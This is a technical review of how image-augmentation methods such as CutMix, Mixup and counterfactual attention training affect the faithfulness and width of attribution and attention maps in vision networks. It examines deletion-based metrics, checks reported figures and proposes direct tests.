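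Subtracting the random curve also changed the ranking. PixMix had the highest score on plain deletion but fell below ordinary training after the subtraction. If subtraction is the right correction, PixMix's lead on the plain test came from tolerating missing pixels.

As evidence that it is, Won and colleagues report that, across the six ImageNet networks, the random-order score has a correlation of 0.869 with plain deletion and −0.192 with Inter-Model Deletion. The 0.869 appears to rest on a misprint. The paper gives 63.14 as the average plain-deletion score for ordinary training, but the scores in that row average 68.14, which lowers the correlation to about 0.75. With six networks, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the corrected correlation is no longer significant.

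The fall to −0.192 is also less informative than it looks, because subtracting a quantity from a score tends to lower the score's correlation with that quantity. If the plain and random scores were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the subtraction alone would produce a correlation of about −0.71. The worthless maps above support the correction better than either reported correlation does.

### A perfect map can still lose points

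Inter-Model Deletion compares a map's ranking with a random order, but for some networks even a correct ranking can do only slightly better than random. As an example, take a photograph with four equal regions: the briard's head, its coat and two patches of lawn. Each of the three networks in the table has a map that ranks the regions correctly for that network, and the regions are deleted one at a time.

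| The network uses | Least relevant first | Random order | Inter-Model Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the head | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| head and coat, half each | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| head or coat, either is enough | 0.875 | 0.708 | 0.167 |

Each of these scores is the best that any order could achieve, yet the third is less than half the first. The score falls because the network can use more evidence, which is what mixing augmentation should achieve. Jiang and colleagues found more sufficient sets in a ResNet-50 with modern augmentation than in one with older training, so real networks may well change in the same way. Some of the drop in score under CutMix could then come from a change the augmentation was meant to produce.

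Another possible correction is to subtract the random score and then divide the difference by the gap between the random score and 1, which is 0.292 for a network with a random score of 0.708. In the example, this gives the three networks scores of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.57. The third network overtakes the second, and the three perfect maps still get different scores. It would be fairer to compare each map with the best possible order for its network, which would give every map in the table a score of 1, but finding that order in a real photograph requires a search that takes a lot of computation.

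The toy networks show only that a lower score *can* accompany a perfect map, so they don't show that this explains all of the loss. A direct check on CIFAR-10, where Mixup more than halved the score, would be to hide the regions that each network's own map ranks lowest and see whether the Mixup-trained network's output falls more than the ordinary network's.

### The role of mixed labels

CutMix and Mixup change both the images and the labels. Won and colleagues conclude that mixing the labels contributes significantly to the loss. This is plausible because CutMix sets the label by area alone, which somewhat rewards the network for responding to area as well as evidence.

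The individual methods don't fit this account well. RecursiveMix mixes labels and kept its score on ImageNet. PixMix normally keeps the photograph's label, because a fractal belongs to no class, yet it scored below ordinary training. Mixed labels therefore can't be the only cause, and they don't always lower the score. RecursiveMix also trains the network to make consistent predictions for the same content at two sizes. This may offset the effect of its mixed labels, but the comparison doesn't test the two separately.

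Mixed labels could also lower the score by making the network less confident. Inter-Model Deletion is the difference between two areas under probability curves. If training halves every probability, both areas halve and so does the difference, even though the map's ranking of the regions is unchanged.

The study contains an experiment that bears on this, although it involves no mixing at all. Label smoothing moves part of the correct class's label to the other classes. With ten classes and a strength of $\varepsilon$, the target for the correct class is

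$$1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{10},$$

so strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 give targets of 0.91, 0.73 and 0.55. *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023), as the first version of the study was called, raised the general question of how training affects interpretability. In the CIFAR-10 results for label smoothing, the scores of SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation shrank roughly in step with these targets. That is the pattern one would expect if the curves had merely become lower. Grad-CAM's score fell much further, so softer labels seem to have affected its maps, or the network's use of the image, in some additional way.

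Lower confidence could explain the whole loss on CIFAR-10 only if CutMix training had reduced the network's probabilities by about 43% and Mixup training by about 56%. It more likely explains part of the loss. Dividing each curve by the network's probability for the complete image would remove the effect of a uniform reduction.

In earlier experiments, Liang and others varied how Mixup combines labels and concluded that labels mixed in the wrong proportion can make a network underfit. But Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020) point out in *FMix* that performance changed only mildly even when the label proportions were random. If that held for CutMix too, someone who needs reliable maps could leave the labels unmixed without losing much accuracy.

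### Confidence and comparisons between networks

Confidence distorts these tests more clearly in the case of adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen to mislead it. Networks trained this way are called "robust" and are usually less confident. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared five ordinary convolutional networks with robust versions of the same designs. Average confidence on the test images was 0.89 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the robust one.

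With class activation maps, robust and ordinary networks located the object equally well, and the maps looked alike for most images. Their deletion and insertion scores still differed significantly. Robust networks did better on deletion and ordinary networks did better on insertion, whichever family of attribution methods was used.

This version of deletion removes the most relevant pixels first, which gives a network with low probabilities an advantage on this test and a disadvantage on the insertion test. The correlation between these scores and the networks' confidence was as high as 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using such tests to compare networks that differ in confidence.

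Won and colleagues start with the least relevant pixels, which puts the less confident network at a disadvantage. Subtracting the random curve removes the benefit of tolerating missing pixels, but not this disadvantage. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes the wider difficulty that the network's robustness, how the attribution method works and the choice of measure all affect the score, and their effects are hard to separate. It proposes another measure for comparing robust and ordinary networks, but does not settle which measure to trust.

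### Does mixing always spread the map?

Harris and colleagues' own results suggest that mixing doesn't always widen maps. They trained five networks with each kind of augmentation on CIFAR-10, using a variant of ResNet-18, and summed the values in each Grad-CAM heat-map. Averaged over the test images, the sum was 146 for ordinary training, 162 for Mixup and 131 for CutMix. The spread between runs was 3 to 6 points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to one unusual run.

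These sums measure total heat rather than area, so a higher sum can come from a wider map, a hotter one or both. They also don't show whether the heat is in the right place. Harris and colleagues interpret Mixup's higher sum as a sign that more features contribute to the network's decisions. They expected this because of a separate experiment with autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them. Training with Mixup reduced the information that an autoencoder's compressed code held about the original images, from 78.05 to 70.38 by their estimate, while CutMix raised it to 83.17. They suggest that Mixup, unlike CutMix, keeps a network from learning details specific to single images.

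On the same dataset, Mixup raised the total heat and CutMix lowered it, but both lowered the Inter-Model Deletion faithfulness score. This is only weak evidence against a simple trade-off between width and faithfulness, because the two studies used different networks and total heat is a poor measure of width.

Ordinary augmentations that don't mix images can also spread a map. In *Robustness and Overfitting Behavior of Implicit Background Models*, Liu, Lehman and AlRegib (2020) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with each of five augmentations (random crops, flips, rotations, perspective changes and colour changes) and with all five together. They modified the classifier to also produce a map that gave each pixel a value between 0 and 1, close to 1 wherever it detected *any* class. They found that augmentation made the marked regions look smeared and less clearly defined.

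The table gives the share of pixels that scored above one half, along with classification accuracy.

| Training | Marked area | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All the data, no augmentation | 12.8% | 88.6% |
| All the data, all five augmentations | 24.0% | 92.2% |
| A tenth of the data, no augmentation | 23.8% | 57.7% |
| A tenth of the data, all five augmentations | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Augmentation nearly doubled the marked area and improved accuracy when networks were trained on all the data, but with a tenth of the data it more than doubled the area while accuracy fell by two points. So a wider map isn't a reliable sign that the network has learned to recognise more of the object. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks trained with augmentation avoid features specific to single images and mark as large a region as possible, but the researchers didn't hide any regions to test whether the network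 used them.

Networks with larger marked areas did tend to be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. With all the data, the average gap between the two was 7.2% without augmentation and 2.2% with all five augmentations. The cut-off is fixed at one half and the map comes from the same scores as the prediction, so a change in confidence might also alter the marked area directly. Smearing and better calibration would then have the same cause, and neither would require the network to use more of the image.

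### Attention maps

Won and colleagues' five attribution methods don't include raw attention, so their main results don't show how mixing affects an attention map. They also tested a vision transformer trained with TokenMixup, which uses the network's attention to decide which tokens to mix, but results from one augmentation designed for transformers may not apply to others. Tetkova (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, points out that the study also doesn't consider what happens when the test images are altered.

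Attention maps may behave differently from Grad-CAM maps. Any attention weight that the briard's coat gains must be lost elsewhere, whereas a Grad-CAM map can gain heat on the coat without losing any on the head. Training could also flatten the attention weights while the value vectors change to compensate. The attention map would then be wider even though each patch contributed as much as before. Whether the map had become less faithful would depend on how well the narrow map had matched those contributions.

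## Can augmentation widen attention and keep it tied to the causes of the output?

Augmentation can widen an attention map without weakening its link to the output if the network learns to use the added regions. Several training methods aim for something like this by changing one thing, such as an image region or an attention map, and holding something else constant. Their published results are mostly accuracy and overlap with objects, so the evidence that the methods succeed is indirect.

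### Training on the effect of the attention map

In counterfactual attention learning (CAL), Rao and colleagues train the network to increase the effect of its attention map, meaning the change in the class scores when a substitute replaces the learned map. For each training image, they draw a random map with values between 0 and 2 as the substitute, and put the effect into a cross-entropy loss with the correct label $y$:

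$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{CE}(Y_{\text{effect}},y)+\mathcal L_{\text{others}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{others}}$ includes the ordinary classification loss.

The effect loss can stay high after the ordinary loss has saturated. Suppose a network prefers "briard" to another breed by a margin of 12 with its learned map and 11.5 with a random map. The ordinary loss is about 0.000006, so it hardly changes the weights. But the two margins differ by only 0.5, which gives an effect loss of 0.47. If training lowers the margin with the random map to 7 and the other stays at 12, the effect loss drops to 0.007.

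Rao and colleagues used the CUB bird photographs to compare CAL with three simpler ways of regulating attention. Attention dropout randomly sets parts of the attention maps to zero, entropy regularisation rewards evenly spread attention, and attention normalisation rescales the maps. The baseline already included WS-DAN's attention cropping and dropping.

| Training | Accuracy | mIoU with the bird's box |
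|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.3% | 54.2% |
| Attention dropout | 88.9% | 50.3% |
| Entropy regularisation | 88.7% | 51.1% |
| Attention normalisation | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| CAL | 90.6% | 67.4% |

Rewarding spread directly made the maps fit the birds worse, while CAL improved the fit by 13.2 points. The maps may not have become wider, however, because fit is measured as the IoU between the bird's box and a rectangle around the high attention scores. A rectangle that lies inside the box and fills 54% of it gets an IoU of 54%, and so does one that contains the box and is 85% larger. CAL could therefore have improved the fit by adding parts of the bird or by removing stray attention elsewhere, and Rao and colleagues show examples of both.

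The effect loss is meant to keep attention off backgrounds that happen to go with a species, such as the sky, and it does so when the background fills most of the picture. If sky covers 80% of a photograph, a random map already puts about 80% of its attention there, so a learned map of the same average strength has little advantage over it when placed entirely on the sky. If the bird's head covers 4%, a random map puts only about 4% of its attention there, so a learned map gains far more by marking the head. The loss therefore favors concentrated evidence, but it doesn't particularly encourage attention to the rest of the bird. A small patch of background that identified the species would also have a large effect.

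The choice of substitute map also matters. On CUB, accuracy was 90.2% with a uniform map, 90.4% with maps from other images in the batch, and 90.6% with random maps. Reversed maps, which are high wherever the learned map is low, gave 89.2%, no better than the baseline. Rao and colleagues suggest that a reversed map is too easy to beat, so the network learns little from training against it.

### From random maps to learned ones

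CDAL uses a similar effect loss to identify which generator made a fake image. In *Learning Counterfactually Decoupled Attention for Open-World Model Attribution*, Zheng, Gong and colleagues test it mainly on faces from 20 forgery methods. Training images from eight of these methods are labeled with their generator. Images from the other twelve are unlabeled, and the network has to group them by generator.

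A forged face shows both a person and any traces the generator left. Zheng and colleagues found that a face-recognition network grouped forgeries by person, regardless of the method used to produce them. An attribution network that learned people's faces could therefore do well on the labelled images and fail on new ones.

They describe the network with this causal graph:

$$X\to A\to Y,\qquad X\to Y,$$

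where $X$ is the image's features, $A$ the attention maps and $Y$ the predicted generator. The features affect the prediction both directly and through the attention maps.

The graph describes the network's computation but omits the real generator and the person in the picture, which both influence $X$. It therefore can't separate the generator's traces from the person's features, so the training losses have to do that.

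CDAL has two branches that compute attention maps from the same features. Both have the same design but separate weights. The factual maps $F_1,\dots,F_M$ should mark the generator's traces, and the counterfactual maps $C_1,\dots,C_M$ should mark everything else, such as the person's identity and the background. A shared classifier makes one prediction from each set, and the effect loss again compares their difference with the correct label:

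$$Y_{\text{effect}}=Y_F-Y_C,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{causal}}=\mathrm{CE}(Y_{\text{effect}},y).$$

CAL uses a random substitute, which the network can't change. In CDAL, the counterfactual branch also learns, so the effect can grow because that branch gets worse.

Suppose there are two possible generators and the factual maps favour the right one by a margin of 2. If the counterfactual maps contain no information about the generator, their margin is 0, the effect is 2 and the loss is 0.13. If they favour the wrong generator by 3, the effect is 5 and the loss falls to 0.007. But a counterfactual branch that reliably picks the wrong generator must have information about the right one, since reversing its choice would identify it. The effect loss alone can therefore reward counterfactual maps that mark the traces they should leave out.

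A second loss should prevent this by making the counterfactual prediction uniform across generators, so that it gives no hint of the right one. Zheng and colleagues define it as the entropy of that prediction,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{decor}}=-\sum Y_C\log Y_C,$$

and write that training maximises it. But the formula for the total loss, which training minimises, *adds* $\eta_2\mathcal L_{\text{decor}}$. With a positive $\eta_2$, this would lower the entropy and make the counterfactual prediction more confident. In the example, the entropy is 0.69 when the counterfactual maps contain no information and 0.19 when they confidently favour the wrong generator, so both losses would favour the second outcome.

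A negative $\eta_2$ or a missing minus sign would resolve the contradiction, but the main text mentions neither. The sign in the released code would show which version the experiments used. Adding this loss raised the adjusted Rand index on unlabelled generators from 71.75 to 75.08, but that gain doesn't show what the counterfactual maps marked.

### The augmentation step

Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for augmenting the features. New images may contain unfamiliar faces and noise, and a fully synthetic face can have traces in many places. They want the maps to cover more of the image while "maintaining causal consistency". The step works as follows:

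1. Noise, blur and similar operations alter the features $X$ to give $X^{\text{aug}}$.
2. The method samples one factual map $F_s$, with a higher probability for maps that hold more of the total energy.
3. It combines the original and altered features:
$$X^{\text{aug}}\leftarrow X*F_s+X^{\text{aug}}*C,$$
where $*$ multiplies the values position by position and $C$ is the counterfactual attention.
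4. Both branches compute new attention maps from the result.
5. A further loss keeps the features selected by the *other* factual maps close to what they were.

Take two cells whose original features both have the value 2 and whose altered features both have the value 3. The sampled factual map gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the counterfactual map gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The new values are

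$$2\times0.9+3\times0.1=2.1,\qquad 2\times0.1+3\times0.9=2.9.$$

The first cell stays close to its original value, and the second takes most of the alteration.

This is a weighted average only because the two weights for each cell add up to 1, which the formula doesn't require. If both maps gave a cell a weight of 0.9, its new value would be 4.5, higher than both the original and altered values. If both gave it 0.1, its new value would be 0.5, which would nearly erase the cell.

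The loss in step 5 is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aug}}=\frac1M\sum_{i\ne s}\left|X*F_i-X^{\text{aug}}*F_i^{\text{aug}}\right|.$$

The loss keeps each weighted feature constant, which may require the attention weight to change. Suppose another factual map gave the second cell a weight of 0.5, so its weighted feature was 2 × 0.5 = 1. The cell's value is now 2.9, so the loss for that cell is zero only if the weight falls to 1/2.9, or about 0.34.

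The loss leaves out the sampled map, which allows that map to change, but it does not reward the map for marking a region that no map marked before. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless say that leaving the map out encourages the network to explore other traces.

Unlike erasing augmentation, CDAL preserves the regions the sampled map marks and disturbs other regions, so the network can still use the familiar evidence and has little need for more. It may even learn to rely on that evidence more heavily.

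The sampling could still spread attention across regions that the factual maps already mark. When the method samples a map of the eyes, it preserves the eyes and may disturb the mouth, and it may do the reverse when it samples a map of the mouth. Training would then encourage the network to use both, which could raise a weak region above a map's cut-off. This would widen the map much as random erasing does, but only within the regions already marked.

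### Does CDAL do what it claims?

Zheng and colleagues added CDAL to CPL, an earlier attribution method, one part at a time. The table gives the results for the unlabelled generators. Accuracy is the share of images in the right group after the best matching of groups to generators. The first version with factual maps uses random counterfactual maps.

| Version | Accuracy | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
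| CPL | 75.21% | 65.71 |
| + factual maps | 81.78% | 70.34 |
| + learned counterfactual maps | 84.05% | 73.54 |
| + augmentation step | 86.02% | 76.98 |

The augmentation step added 1.97 points of accuracy and 3.44 points on the index, nearly a third of the index's total gain. Ordinary attention doesn't explain the improvement, because adding it to CPL without the rest of CDAL lowered the index to 58.81 and accuracy to 70.37%.

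The 3.44 points are hard to trust as an exact figure. Each branch mixes several sets of learned filters to suit the image, and the main results use four sets. With two, three or six sets, the complete method scored between 72.0 and 72.6 on the index, below the 73.54 of the version without augmentation. Changing the number of sets therefore affected the score more than adding augmentation did.

A second comparison makes the size of the gain even less certain. Zheng and colleagues also replaced the learned counterfactual maps with random ones. For unlabelled generators, their "random" row has the same three scores as the row without augmentation: 84.05% accuracy, an index of 73.54 and a third grouping score of 80.86. Two different experiments are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places on all three scores, and the main text doesn't explain the match.

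If the scores belong to the version with learned maps and no augmentation, the step did add 3.44 points. If they belong to a version with random maps and augmentation, the step added 3.20 points to that version, and its contribution with learned maps is unknown. The step also raised the index from 27.95 to 29.65 on GAN-generated images from a separate collection, which offers some independent support.

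All these scores measure how well the network groups fakes, not which regions its maps highlight. The main paper doesn't report a coverage score or a deletion test.

The example maps don't show a widening either. Zheng and colleagues describe CPL as attending to "broader, less focused regions" and CDAL as picking out patterns specific to each generator. By their account, CDAL's attention is narrower than the baseline's, which they consider an advantage. The examples don't compare CDAL with and without augmentation, so augmentation could still have widened maps that the rest of the method had narrowed.

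"Causal consistency" has a weaker meaning here than in the definition used so far. The step preserves features where the factual map is high, whether or not those features reveal the generator. Suppose all the labelled images from one generator show the same actor, and the factual map marks his eyes because they identify him. The augmentation then preserves the eyes and may disturb traces of the generator in the background. The prediction may stay stable because the model recognises the actor rather than those traces.

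To test the claim, researchers could train CDAL with and without the augmentation step and find the regions highlighted only in the augmented network's maps. They could then blur those regions in the images and compare how much each network's score for the correct generator drops. A larger drop in the augmented network would show that it had come to depend on the new regions.

### Weakening the evidence behind a prediction

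Subset-Selected Counterfactual Augmentation (SS-CA) does nearly the opposite of CDAL's augmentation step. It finds the regions that the network's current prediction depends on, weakens them and trains the network on the altered image with the original label. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this because a network may recognise a swan from one part, such as its head, even though its neck or wings would also identify it.

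For a photograph of a goose, the method first picks a rival class at random from those with the highest scores, such as "coot". It divides the image into regions and builds a set $S$, adding whichever region most increases

$$\lambda_1 f_{\text{coot}}(I\setminus S)+\lambda_2\big(1-f_{\text{goose}}(I\setminus S)\big)+\lambda_1\big(1-f_{\text{coot}}(S)\big)+\lambda_2f_{\text{goose}}(S).$$

The first two terms are high if removing $S$ shifts the prediction towards "coot". The last two are high if $S$ alone is enough for the model to predict "goose". The search therefore looks for regions that are both necessary and sufficient, and it stops when the prediction changes or after a set number of steps. The method is called Counterfactual LIMA, after LIMA, an attribution method that looks for a small set of regions sufficient to restore the prediction.

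Blacking out the goose's head would leave an unnatural hole, so SS-CA fills the area with a mixture of a low-frequency version of the image, a blurred version and the average colour. It uses the resulting image for training only if the fill reduces the margin of "goose" over the strongest competing class and the network still predicts "goose".

Suppose the margin is 6 in the original photograph and 1 after the fill. The loss has a slope of about 0.0025 at a margin of 6 and 0.27 at a margin of 1, so the altered image gives a training signal about 100 times as strong. The network can lower the loss by relying more on the goose's neck and wings, which are intact. But the blurred head may still contain some evidence, so the network can also learn to recognise blurred heads.

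The last condition excludes the hardest cases. If the margin fell to −0.5, the slope would be 0.62, but SS-CA would discard the image because the network would no longer predict "goose". Chen and colleagues include the condition to preserve the image's meaning, but the network's prediction is a poor check of meaning because a person might still see a goose in an image that the network gets wrong. Such an image would show the network's dependence on one part most clearly.

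The table gives results for CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Chen and colleagues kept its image encoder fixed and trained a classifier on ImageNet. They also tested it on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other depictions of ImageNet classes.

| Source of the altered regions | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| No altered regions | 71.44% | 31.63% |
| Grad-CAM | 71.57% | 31.72% |
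| LIMA | 71.78% | 32.03% |
| Counterfactual LIMA | 72.35% | 34.77% |
| Counterfactual LIMA with the mixed fill | 77.14% | 49.67% |

Choosing regions more faithfully seems to help a little, but most of the gain came from the fill (14.9 of the 18.0 points on ImageNet-R). These comparisons don't include random regions with the same fill, so they can't show how much the counterfactual search contributes. That control matters because DeVries and Taylor found that erasing random squares improved accuracy as much as erasing the most active areas.

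The benefit also depended on the network. ResNet-101's ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.01% to 78.93%, although its ImageNet-R accuracy rose from 36.79% to 38.42%.

Chen and colleagues also report greater robustness to noise, blur and changes in brightness. With CLIP on a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 4.0 points across six such alterations. But accuracy on unaltered images rose too, by 3.2 points, so the alterations still reduced accuracy by about as much as before.

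The trained networks are scored by accuracy, which doesn't measure whether they use more of each object. SS-CA's search could test this directly. If training had taught the network to use the goose's neck and wings, the search should have to remove more regions before the prediction changed. A wider attribution map might then be justified, because the network would be using more of the object.

### Requiring maps to agree

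Another approach adds a loss that compares maps directly. The segmentation method SEAM, introduced by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, compares the class activation maps of a photograph and a resized copy. If the copy is a third of the size, the map should shrink with it and otherwise stay the same, a property called equivariance. For a transformation $T$ and a network that turns an image $I$ into a map $M(I)$, the loss is

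$$\mathcal L_{\text{ER}}=\lVert M(T(I))-T(M(I))\rVert_1.$$

SEAM also has a module that smooths the map by replacing each cell's score with a weighted average over cells with similar features. Two more loss terms compare the smoothed map of each copy with the *unsmoothed* map of the other. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues compared the two smoothed maps with each other, and the module soon assigned every pixel in an image to the same class, which can make the maps agree perfectly but leaves them uninformative.

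On the VOC training images, the mIoU rose from 47.43% to 49.90% with the equivariance loss alone, and to 55.08% with the smoothing module and its losses. Focusing those losses on the pixels that matched worst raised it to 55.41%. Each figure uses the best cut-off for that method, so a general rise in the scores can't explain the gain. Training the baseline on a wider range of image sizes gave 46.72%, so resizing alone didn't produce the improvement.

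SEAM's maps were more consistent across image sizes. When Wang and colleagues tested single sizes from half to twice the original, the baseline's mIoU varied by 7.3 points and SEAM's by 2.9. SEAM's maps also missed less of the objects and marked less of the background, relative to the area they marked correctly. This is better evidence of wider object coverage than a rise in mIoU alone.

The equivariance loss does not ensure that a map covers the evidence. A map that always marked only a briard's head would satisfy the loss perfectly, and so would one that always marked the lawn instead.

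The smoothing module also weakens the link between the final map and the network's output, because SEAM computes its class scores from the unsmoothed map. Suppose a head cell contributes 10 to the briard score, a coat cell contributes 1.2, and the two have a feature similarity of 0.5. Smoothing changes these values to 7.1 and 4.1, so the coat cell rises from 12% to 58% of the head cell's value, even though its contribution to the briard score is the same. The extra losses pull the unsmoothed map towards the smoothed one during training, so part of the widening may reflect a real change in the network. The published mIoU figures don't measure how large that part is.

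Agreement between *different* attribution methods is the aim of ATCON, by Mirzazadeh, Dubost and colleagues (2022), in *ATCON*. They fine-tune an already trained classifier, without using labels, until Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation mark similar areas of the same image. The method:

1. computes a Grad-CAM map and a guided-backpropagation map;
2. uses the second map to dim the parts of the image with low scores;
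3. computes Grad-CAM again on the dimmed image;
4. changes the network to increase the correlation between the two Grad-CAM maps.

The method is meant for small training sets. On VOC, fine-tuning raised the mIoU between Grad-CAM maps and object boxes by 1.8 points and the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, by 2.9 points. On video clips of hospital patients, the F1 score rose by 6.6 points.

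Mirzazadeh and colleagues point out that when two methods disagree, the network may have learned the wrong features or the methods may be misrepresenting it. Fine-tuning changes the network in either case, so if guided backpropagation highlighted the wrong regions, the network changes to fit the wrong map. They also note that some attribution methods tend to mark strong edges whether or not they are relevant, and training for agreement could spread that error to Grad-CAM. Training for correlation also doesn't favor wider maps, since two maps that cover only a dog's head agree as well as two that cover the whole dog.

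### What stays constant in each method

None of the five methods mixes labels, so they avoid any loss of faithfulness that mixed labels may cause. The table compares what each method changes and what it holds constant, using the example of a network that identifies briards mainly by the lawn behind them.

| Method | What changes | What stays constant | Effect on a network that uses the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
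| CAL | The attention map | The image features | Allows a map of the lawn, but favours smaller evidence if the lawn fills the picture |
| CDAL | Features outside the sampled factual map | Features inside it, and the features selected by the other factual maps | Preserves the lawn wherever the sampled map marks it |
| SS-CA | Regions the prediction depends on | The label and the predicted class | Weakens the lawn, so the dog matters more |
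| SEAM | The size of the image | The map, after resizing | Allows a map of the lawn |
| ATCON | The attribution method | The area marked | Allows a map of the lawn if both methods mark it |

A map can be stable and still be wrong, so SEAM and ATCON can't correct a network that relies on the lawn, and CDAL could reinforce that reliance.

SS-CA is the only one of these methods that identifies decisive regions by hiding them and then trains the network to depend on them less. But it can help only if the network already gets some evidence from the dog. If the network used only the lawn, the fill would either leave enough grass for the network to give the same answer or change the answer, in which case SS-CA would discard the image.
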